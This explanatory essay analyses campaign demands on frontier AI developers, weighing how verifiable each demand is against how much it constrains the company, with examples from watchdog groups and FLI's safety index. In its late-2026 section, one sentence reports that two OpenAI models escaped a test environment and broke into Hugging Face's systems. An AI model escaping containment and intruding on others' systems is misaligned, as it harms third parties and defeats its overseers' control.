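# Designing campaign demands for AI developers: verifiable asks and substantive constraints

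## What a campaign demand is and who makes them

AI companies decide for themselves, in most respects, how thoroughly to test a new model, what to tell the public about it and when to hold it back. Campaign groups, watchdogs and some of the companies' own employees try to influence those decisions by asking for something specific and making refusal uncomfortable. They mainly target frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their demands range from posting an internal policy on a website to halting work on new models. Campaigners often face a trade-off between how easily outsiders can verify that a company has met a demand and how much the demand constrains the company. Anyone can check whether a policy is on a website, but posting it requires almost nothing of the company, whereas a halt would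 require a great deal and be hard for outsiders to confirm.

### Demand, concession, pledge and law

A demand is a specific act that a campaign asks a named company to perform or promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project, proposed identifying a campaign's target as the institution that could end the campaign by doing what the campaigners want. This test also helps distinguish demands from complaints. A company told to "publish your safety policy by March" knows what would end the campaign, which it wouldn't know if it were only told to "stop being reckless."

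A concession is whatever the company grants in response to a demand, and it may be less than campaigners asked for. If they ask for a whistleblowing policy and figures on how the company handles reports, the company might publish only the policy. Some concessions are complete once made, such as publishing a document. Others are pledges, which are public promises about future conduct that last only as long as management is willing to keep them. A law makes a commitment binding, meaning that someone outside the company, usually a regulator or a court, can compel the company to keep it or penalize the company for breaking it.

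### Who makes demands

The Midas Project took its method from animal welfare campaigns. Groups such as The Humane League threatened to expose individual food companies over eggs from caged hens, and nearly every US food company eventually promised to go cage-free, though Johnston concedes that it is unclear how many will keep the promise. His group's first target was Cognition, a startup that makes Devin, a coding agent that browses the web, writes code and runs it largely on its own. The group demanded that Cognition publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, of the kind most leading developers already had. Johnston picked Cognition because it sold a risky product, lagged on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign.

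One reader of the launch announcement pointed out that Cognition seemed to build on models other companies had trained, and that much of the serious risk lay with those companies. Another suspected that AI companies worry more about losing staff and attracting regulation than about their public image, which would make employees and policymakers the better audience. Johnston largely agreed about where the risk lay, but answered that a new group should start with campaigns it could win. The Midas Project has since challenged the largest AI companies. In June 2025, it and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, released a dossier on OpenAI's leadership and restructuring plans, which the Tech Oversight Project announced in a press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

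PauseAI, a volunteer-heavy protest organisation active in more than 14 countries, directs its main demand at governments. PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty banning the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless the system's safety can be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. An international agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would approve large training runs. PauseAI goes to governments because it does not expect any company to give up its competitive position while rivals carry on. Its request to companies is smaller. In February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google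 and Meta to ask chief executives to say publicly that they support a pause.

Stop the AI Race, a protest group that Michaël Trazzi helps to organise in San Francisco, designed its demand to address that competitive worry. It asks the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined one of the group's marches, admired the demand because it set a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. For a march by thirteen groups in July 2026, Trazzi explicitly included China among the parties that would have to stop. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that on 17 September dozens of marchers also called for a global treaty, a local "AI state of emergency" and resignations by OpenAI and Anthropic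 staff.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin and formerly called OAISIS, asks for something much smaller. It supports insiders who want to report dangers, and since July 2025 it has called on developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only developer AIWI could name that had done so (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). AIWI's *AI Companies* grades companies by level. Level 1, the minimum AIWI asks for, requires publishing the full policy. Level 2 also requires publishing evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who "left" after reporting.

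Report cards are another way to press a company. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers in six categories. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and that no company earned an A in any category. Other groups can use FLI's recommendations in their own campaigns. An earlier edition of the index called on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, and AIWI cited it in support of its own call. FLI made a far larger demand in its open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

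Employees can see inside the companies, which gives them an advantage over all these groups. In one open letter quoted by AIWI, current and former staff asked companies to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Not every staff letter contains a demand on a company. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which staff asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development but did not ask any developer to slow down now.

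### The documents and promises that demands refer to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the developer names a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It then sets a level at which that capability becomes intolerable without extra safeguards, and describes the tests and safeguards it will use. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and its top tier is called "critical". Nolan notes that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that tier until it can build better controls. Developers write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023 in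 *Published company policies*.

A system card, or model card, is the developer's report on a particular model's capabilities and safety tests, published when the model is released. An outsider can compare it with the framework, where the developer states what it intends to do with its models in general, to see whether the developer reports the tests it promised to run. This comparison is limited because the developer also decides how much of the results to publish.

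Both kinds of document owe something to promises that companies made to governments. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised:

- to have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
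- to guard unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against theft;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
- to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

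Checking whether a report exists is easy, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritise" research. The final promise describes something an AI company would like to do anyway. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the document provides for no inspector or penalty.

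The Seoul commitments went further on the most severe risks. Sixteen companies signed the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk under the threshold.

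A document with a due date is easy to verify, and the promise to hold back a model would be costly to keep. But each company chooses its own thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets signatories change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. They can also withhold some commercially sensitive details. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement at the time and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

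### From a demand to lower risk

Campaigners ultimately want less danger from AI, and a demand achieves that only indirectly. The company has to concede something and follow through, and its actions have to make an accident or misuse less likely or less harmful.

Often the company concedes nothing. No leading lab stopped training for six months after the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2023 letter, and Cognition did not answer The Midas Project's emails. Some companies fight back. The Information reported that one unnamed developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, and FLI's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* covers OpenAI's subpoenas against nonprofit critics. A company may also make a statement that commits it to very little. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he would support a pause in principle, which leaves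 DeepMind free to carry on, and PauseAI's marchers held him up as an example to other chief executives for saying it.

Developers then fail to carry out their concessions, or withdraw them. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In December 2025, well past the Seoul deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a safety framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices instead. FLI's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause,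 according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

A company can do what it promised and barely reduce the risk. A published whistleblowing policy may be full of gaps, and AIWI itself warns that even an excellent one fails if managers retaliate informally. Safety frameworks can be too vague to restrain anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found commitments so loose that readers could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The choice of target also matters. If the commenter on the Cognition campaign was right, that startup could have published an excellent policy while the larger dangers still came from the companies training the underlying models.

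It can also be hard to tell whether a campaign caused a developer to act. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, praised Anthropic for preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal. AIWI had been lobbying developers, in public and in private, to publish these policies. Its campaign may have persuaded Anthropic, or Anthropic may have been going to publish anyway, and the order of events isn't enough to tell which.

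### The situation in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI executives were themselves talking about slowing down. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its training and that developers "may have to pace" their progress, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier". At the September march in San Francisco, Trazzi said that the US government had already rebuffed industry leaders' requests to regulate AI.

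## How being verifiable differs from being a real constraint

Sam Altman has said that developers may have to pace their progress. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps to that statement, and it may not change what OpenAI does. These weaknesses are separate, because a company could make the statement checkable by naming an action and a date, yet choose an action it had already planned.

### When a demand is verifiable

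A demand is verifiable if a named party can obtain the evidence to check whether the company complied. Calling a demand verifiable therefore means little until someone specifies who will check, what evidence they will use and how soon they will know.

Two of the White House commitments differ in how easily the public can verify them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) defines what counts as keeping each. To keep the promise to reward people who report flaws, a company must have a reward scheme that covers its flagship model, which anyone can confirm by reading the scheme's terms. To keep the promise to guard model weights, a company must limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, and restricting access to code or data doesn't count. The public can read a company's statement that it does this but can't check the statement against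 the company's internal access records.

An auditor might see those records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors get secure access to model internals, governance records, staff interviews and figures on how a company divides its computing power. They rank audits in four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So a demand can be verifiable in principle even if no auditor can yet verify it.

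Employees often know more than any auditor, but each sees only part of the company and may risk their job by passing evidence on. A court can compel documents and testimony, though usually long after the event, and a check that takes six months can't stop a release next week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

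Checking that a company published a report is also different from checking that the report is right. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the kinds of claim at issue, including that a model lacks a dangerous capability, has not crossed a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. If a campaign demands "publish your test results", almost no one can verify that the published results are true, even though anyone can confirm that the company published them.

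### When a demand is a constraint

A substantive constraint makes a company act differently than it otherwise would have, and give something up by doing so. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the constraint.

The same problem arises with treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspected that states mostly comply with treaties, despite weak enforcement, because they sign treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had concluded from the high compliance that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this to concluding that rehearsals are useless because a school orchestra cut them by 75 percent and still makes few mistakes, without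 asking whether it had switched to easier music.

A state can comply perfectly with an arms control agreement and hardly change course. The first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. The next, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers but allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly in line with what both sides had planned. Likewise, AI companies that have kept most of their promises may be reliable, or they may have promised only what was easy.

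Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes for the unobservable baseline: what the party was doing when it signed, and where its past trend was heading. These can give different answers. Suppose a developer published its test report on launch day two years ago, a week late last year and a month late this year. A promise to publish within a month would not change current practice, but it would stop the delay from growing. A campaigner who calls such a promise a victory should say which baseline they are using.

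The same demand can also constrain one company and not another. Publishing a safety framework would have been new for Cognition, while most leading developers already had one. A pledge that requires no change when it is signed may start to constrain the company later, when the company has most reason to drop it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome.

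### The four combinations

Both properties come in degrees, but a simple grid is enough to sort most demands.

| | Costs the company little | Changes what the company does, at a cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can check** | Publish a safety framework, whatever it contains | Release no major model until a full test report is public |
| **Outsiders can't easily check** | "Prioritise" research on societal risks | Limit access to model weights to staff who need it |

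A developer can publish a safety framework that restricts almost nothing. One developer had committed to have its dangerous-capability tests in place by the time it deployed models beyond the current frontier in coding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave that developer's framework 0 percent for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient, 0 percent for having a third party verify them, and 10 percent for its plans to develop ways of assuring safety.

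The release condition in the top right is easy to verify and could constrain the company substantially. Anyone can check it by comparing the date of the report with the date of the release. A late report would delay the launch while rivals sold their own models, and an honest report might contain results the company would rather not publish. How much the condition constrains the company depends on what counts as a "full" report. A developer that already publishes a report on launch day would give up very little unless the demand also listed which results the report must include. The condition also leaves the company free to use the model internally before release.

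Limiting access to the weights could matter more for safety than either kind of document, since anyone who steals them has the model. It also slows researchers' daily work. But a company could agree to limit access, fail to do so, and face no public consequence, at least until a leak.

### Why acceptance is evidence that a demand was cheap

The demands that outsiders can verify are often not the ones that constrain a company, because outsiders mostly see documents, dates and appointments, while the expensive decisions about training, security and delay happen inside the company. The way companies choose among demands makes this problem worse.

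Baron and Diermeier, in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model a campaign as a demand, a promised reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for rejecting it. In this model, a company concedes when conceding would hurt it less than the combined effect of the threatened harm and the lost reward. In his study of the US civil rights movement, Luders (2010) similarly distinguished the "concession costs" of giving in from the "disruption costs" that a movement imposes. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, summarize Luders's predictions. A target with low concession costs and high disruption costs gives in, and one in the reverse position resists. If both are high, the target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it follows local custom.

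It follows that a company's "yes" carries information about the demand. Suppose a campaigner can't tell from the wording whether a demand is constraining or symbolic, and puts the chance of each at 50 percent. Suppose also that companies accept 20 percent of constraining demands and 80 percent of symbolic ones. These are invented figures. Out of 100 such demands, 50 are constraining and companies accept 10 of them. The other 50 are symbolic and companies accept 40. That makes 50 acceptances, of which 10 are constraining:

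P(constraining | accepted) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Acceptance has lowered the campaigner's estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent, whereas a refusal would have raised it to 80 percent. A campaign therefore shouldn't treat a quick "yes" as proof that it has won something. Refusals still aren't better than acceptances, because the 10 constraining demands that companies accepted may reduce risk, while the 40 they refused reduce none.

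The size of the drop depends on the acceptance rates. If heavy public pressure raised the acceptance rate for constraining demands to 60 percent, and the rate for symbolic ones stayed at 80 percent, the estimated chance that an accepted demand is constraining would fall from 50 percent to about 43 percent. A concession that a company resisted for a year therefore deserves less suspicion than one it granted immediately. A campaigner who can see from the text that a demand would delay a launch should start with an estimate well above 50 percent.

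Companies may also accept or resist a demand for reasons other than cost. Turner and De Fazio applied Luders's theory to Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers wanted, among other things, an equal vote in local elections. They found that William Craig, the minister of home affairs, kept resisting even as it damaged his position and eventually led to the loss of his post, and they attributed this at least partly to ideology. In an AI company, conviction could instead lead to acceptance. Executives or staff who already believe in a safety measure may accept it even though it is expensive, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of how much it costs.

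### What a concession reveals about the company

Campaigners may also want to know which companies are careful. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly act can reveal something hidden. In its example, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

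A less productive applicant won't get the required education, y*, if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. A more productive applicant will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, the two groups choose differently and the employer can tell them apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't use it to distinguish them.

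A concession has to be harder on a careless company than on a careful one, not just expensive. Posting a general safety policy is about equally easy for both. A large donation to safety research is expensive, but the richest company can afford it most easily, and that company isn't necessarily the most careful. Holding a release until the full test results are public is harder on a careless company, because the delay hurts most if the results are bad or the company hasn't done the tests.

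A company that already behaves as a campaign demands can easily agree, while the company that would have to change most is the most likely to refuse. The campaign may therefore learn a lot about both companies without changing either, although it can still publicise the refusal to customers, recruits and regulators.

Spence's applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers are few and under constant observation, so a broken promise can cost them later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by when the sender pays:

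- "tying hands", such as a public commitment to test models, which costs the sender if it backs down;
- sunk costs, such as money spent at the outset on testing facilities;
- installment costs, such as continuing verification or accounting for the use of chips;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Tying hands is the kind of costly signal that most resembles a campaign pledge, and it depends on verification. A company's promise is not a costly signal if nobody can tell when the company has backed down, because it then faces no penalty for doing so.

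### Estimating what a demand is worth

A campaign with a small staff has to choose. One simple way to compare demands is to multiply three estimates:

value = chance the company concedes × chance it keeps the concession × reduction in risk if it does

The reduction in risk has to be measured against what the company would have done anyway. If the company was already about to publish the policy, demanding it reduces no risk and has no value. Verifiability mainly raises the chance that the company keeps its word. A tighter constraint can reduce risk more, but it usually makes the company less likely to concede and less likely to follow through.

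All the numbers below are invented. One point of risk reduction stands for an arbitrary small amount.

| Demand | Chance conceded | Chance kept | Risk reduction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | 80% | 95% | 1 | 0.76 |
| No release before a full test report | 20% | 70% | 10 | 1.40 |
| Pause frontier training | 2% | 30% | 60 | 0.36 |

On these figures the release condition ranks first, even though companies would refuse it four times out of five. Small changes in the estimated chances would reorder the list. If the chance of winning the release condition fell to 10 percent, its value would be 0.70 and the whistleblowing policy would rank first. If executives' own alarm raised the chance of a pause to 10 percent, the pause would have a value of 1.80 and rank above both. Nobody knows these chances to within a few percentage points, so the formula is more useful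 for identifying the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Two campaigners who rank the demands differently may agree entirely about the risk but disagree about whether a company would ever accept a particular demand.

A company may be less likely to keep a demanding promise than an easy one backed by the same penalty. In an illustrative model of two countries cutting tariffs, Downs and colleagues found that as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the agreement. Two periods of retaliation were enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain cuts beyond about 37 percent. The exact figures are specific to their example.

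### When measured work crowds out the rest

The formula can also mislead because it treats a demand as if it affected only the act it names. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Each worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus the cost of the total effort. When pay for one measured task rises, the worker does more of it. That makes additional effort on every other task more burdensome, so the worker does less of the others.

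Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to focus on the basic skills tested. One teacher in South Carolina gave her geography class the test answers. Similarly, paying factory workers by the piece can raise output but lower quality or wear out the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

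Campaigners reward companies with praise and grades. If a developer gets credit for a long and complete system card, it may move safety staff from investigating strange behaviour in its internal models to writing the card. How far this happens depends on whether the two tasks compete. They may not, because a company can hire another writer, and a card that reports test results gives it a reason to run the tests.

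Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a different remedy, restricting whatever competes with the unmeasured work. Employers have the most reason to limit outside business on company time when they can't measure how well someone does the main job. The release condition works a little like this. The launch competes with testing for the company's attention, and the company can't launch until it has reported on the testing, though it may still rush the tests.

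### The case for asking first for what outsiders can check

The Midas Project and AIWI both started with documents that anyone could look for on a website. The argument for starting there runs roughly as follows:

1. A campaign can hold a company to a promise only if someone can tell whether the company kept it.
2. Companies concede checkable demands more readily, because they know exactly what would end the campaign.
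3. Each concession that a company keeps puts the campaign in a better position to win the next.
4. Pressing for checkable acts doesn't make the company's unseen conduct worse.
5. So campaigns should ask first for what outsiders can check.

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. Under the naval treaty the great powers signed after the First World War, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about. A campaign therefore has reason to plan its response before making a demand, but it still needs verification because it can't respond to a breach it doesn't detect.

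The claim that companies concede checkable demands more readily is weaker, because they may agree to them only when complying is easy. A company can even be less willing to accept a demand because it is checkable, since others will catch it if it fails. A campaign can ask for something both clear and difficult to meet, but defending the advice on that basis gives up the promise of easy wins that made it attractive.

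Concessions don't always help a movement. In November 1968 Northern Ireland's government answered the civil rights campaign with a reform package that abolished companies' extra votes but did not give everyone a vote in local elections. Turner and De Fazio note that this let the government claim to support voter equality and that the package split the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while the student-led People's Democracy planned another march. A campaign can reduce this danger by stating beforehand what a partial concession would leave undone, though it can't force its allies to keep going.

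Checkable demands may lead a company to neglect work that outsiders can't see (the multitask problem) or to use visible gestures as a substitute for it (safety-washing). The best reply is to demand checkable acts that the company can't perform without also doing the less visible work. A detailed test report meets that standard better than a statement of principles. Given these replies, the argument supports a narrower rule than originally claimed. When two demands are about equally likely to succeed and would reduce risk by about the same amount, a campaign should ask first for the one that outsiders can check.

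## Symbolic concessions and safety-washing

A company can grant a demand in name only. It publishes the policy or announces the programme, takes the credit and carries on much as before. Safety-washing means gaining a reputation for safety from statements or measures that do little to reduce risk. A company can do this even if nobody there intends to deceive.

### What counts as safety-washing

Suppose a developer promises to let outsiders test its models before release. If it invites a tester for one afternoon and then advertises the model as "independently tested", it is safety-washing. If it lets outsiders test for help with biological weapons but not for hacking, and says so, it has partly complied without misleading anyone. If it replaces a test with a better one because researchers found that the old test gives false reassurance, it is revising the policy in good faith. If it opens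 one model to testers this year and names the next two it will open, that could be a first step towards wider testing.

On the day of an announcement, safety-washing can look like partial compliance, a policy revision or a first step. Partial compliance becomes safety-washing when the company presents it as full compliance. A revision deserves suspicion if it comes just as the old rule was about to delay a launch. Nobody can properly judge a first step until the second is due, so it helps to get a date for the second.

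A company's motives are harder to establish than its conduct. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals. Companies under identical pressure failed to practise their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where head office did not coordinate the response, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. Both kinds of gap may be equally dangerous, but they probably need different remedies. A company that is muddling through may only need to put someone in charge, while one that is faking needs a reason to fear being caught.

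Researchers also use "safety-washing" in a narrower, technical sense. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with their scores on tests of general capability. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

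### Policies that nobody practises

"Decoupling" is organisation theorists' term for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its people do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea in 1977 from their work on schools, where official standards appeared to satisfy governments and communities while teachers kept to their own routines. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) summarises the argument that decoupling lets an organisation stay legitimate to outsiders while remaining flexible inside.

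Some of the clearest figures on symbolic concessions come from executive pay. In the 1980s large investors were pressing American companies to make chief executives more accountable to shareholders. Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash only if the company meets performance targets over several years. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 large and medium-sized companies and found 197 such adoptions between 1985 and 1991. In 102 of those cases, the company announced a plan but granted no awards under it.

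Westphal and Zajac then measured how much each company's shares outperformed those of similarly risky companies over the two days around the announcement. They also noted whether the company had explained the plan as a way to align executives' interests with shareholders'.

| Average excess return over two days | Awards granted | No awards granted |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Plans explained as aligning interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
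| Plans without that explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded the empty plans about as much as the real ones, and rewarded both more when the company used the right language. The gains had not faded a year later. Shares also rose after empty announcements at companies where large institutions held much of the stock, so small shareholders were not the only ones misled.

Companies normally announced a new plan and its first awards in the same mailing to shareholders. Investors could therefore have verified that there were no awards, but too few people checked.

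In a 2001 study, Westphal and Zajac examined which companies announce plans without carrying them out, using 544 share buyback plans that large US companies adopted between 1986 and 1990. A buyback plan specifies how many of its own shares a company may buy from investors but not when, so management can buy a few or none. Companies carried out less of their plans when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because most directors had joined after the chief executive. They also carried out less when they shared directors with other companies that had not followed through. Westphal and Zajac's explanation is that executives and directors learn from one another that a company can announce a plan without carrying it out. AI developers watch each other closely, so if one company makes an empty promise and goes unpunished, the others may well learn that they can do the same.

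### Policies that people practise without effect

A company can also do everything its policy requires and still miss the policy's purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that growing pressure for accountability pushes organisations to align their practices with their policies, so the usual idea of decoupling, as a gap between policy and practice, needs rethinking. They drew attention to a second gap, between what an organisation does and what it is trying to achieve. This gap is most common where outsiders struggle to see what an organisation does, trace cause and effect, or measure results.

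All three difficulties apply to frontier AI. A developer may run every dangerous-capability test it promised and still test for the wrong dangers. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index complained that even the strongest companies had an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and didn't discuss how they choose which risks to test for. The test results may also have no effect on what the developer does. According to FLI, xAI had no procedure connecting a breached danger threshold to a release decision.

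Efforts to make companies follow a safety policy can make the policy less effective. The surest way to get companies to comply is to set concrete, uniform rules and check that they follow them. But when nobody knows exactly which practices make a model safer, a rigid rule may commit every company to the same inadequate test and leave staff no room to look for a better one. This is a reason to review what a demand requires as evidence about the risks improves, not to accept vague promises.

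### Whether a symbolic win does harm

Critics think a symbolic concession is worse than a waste of campaigners' time, because it ends the campaign, makes the company look responsible and persuades governments that they needn't regulate.

The pay study supports both the claim about reputation and the claim about ending the campaign. Investors at the time wanted stronger boards as well as better pay plans. In particular, they wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. Westphal and Zajac's estimates imply that, compared with companies that had adopted no incentive plan in the previous three years, the odds of splitting the two jobs were about 56 percent lower at companies that had adopted an empty plan and about 66 percent lower at those that had adopted a real one.

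Shareholders who got a real incentive plan had some reason to worry less about the board, since the plan already encouraged the chief executive to serve them. Shareholders who got an empty plan reduced their pressure for board reform almost as much, and got neither real incentives nor a reformed board. Westphal and Zajac controlled for company size, profits and how much control the board already had, but they could not assign plans at random, so companies that adopted empty plans may have differed in other ways that made them resist board reform. Investors also have to react to hundreds of companies within days, partly by guessing how other investors will react, whereas a campaign group can spend a month reading one company's policy.

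There is much less evidence that symbolic concessions delay regulation. AI companies made voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, and by mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed AI safety laws that were in force or due to take effect. The commitments did not stop these laws, but no one knows whether the laws would have come sooner or been stricter without them.

Defenders of modest concessions reply that even an empty promise gives critics a standard to hold the company to. A company that has published a policy can be caught breaking it, and its staff can quote it when they argue with management. This works only if someone compares the company's conduct with the promise and the company cares about the result.

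### Holding companies to their words

FLI's AI Safety Index is a large public attempt at that comparison. For the July 2026 edition, FLI staff gathered evidence on the nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The seven reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

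| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four received lower grades and only Meta's grade rose. Changes in the grading may explain some of this, because FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use and one reviewer was new. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade there was a D+, and six companies failed.

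The reviewers also concluded that leaders' rhetoric goes further than their companies' conduct. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, they found that reassuring public statements did not match what the company did commercially or its position on legislation. They contrasted Demis Hassabis's public messages with the political conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, while his company xAI stayed silent on most policy questions. These conclusions are the reviewers' judgements and do not rest on a count of promises kept and broken.

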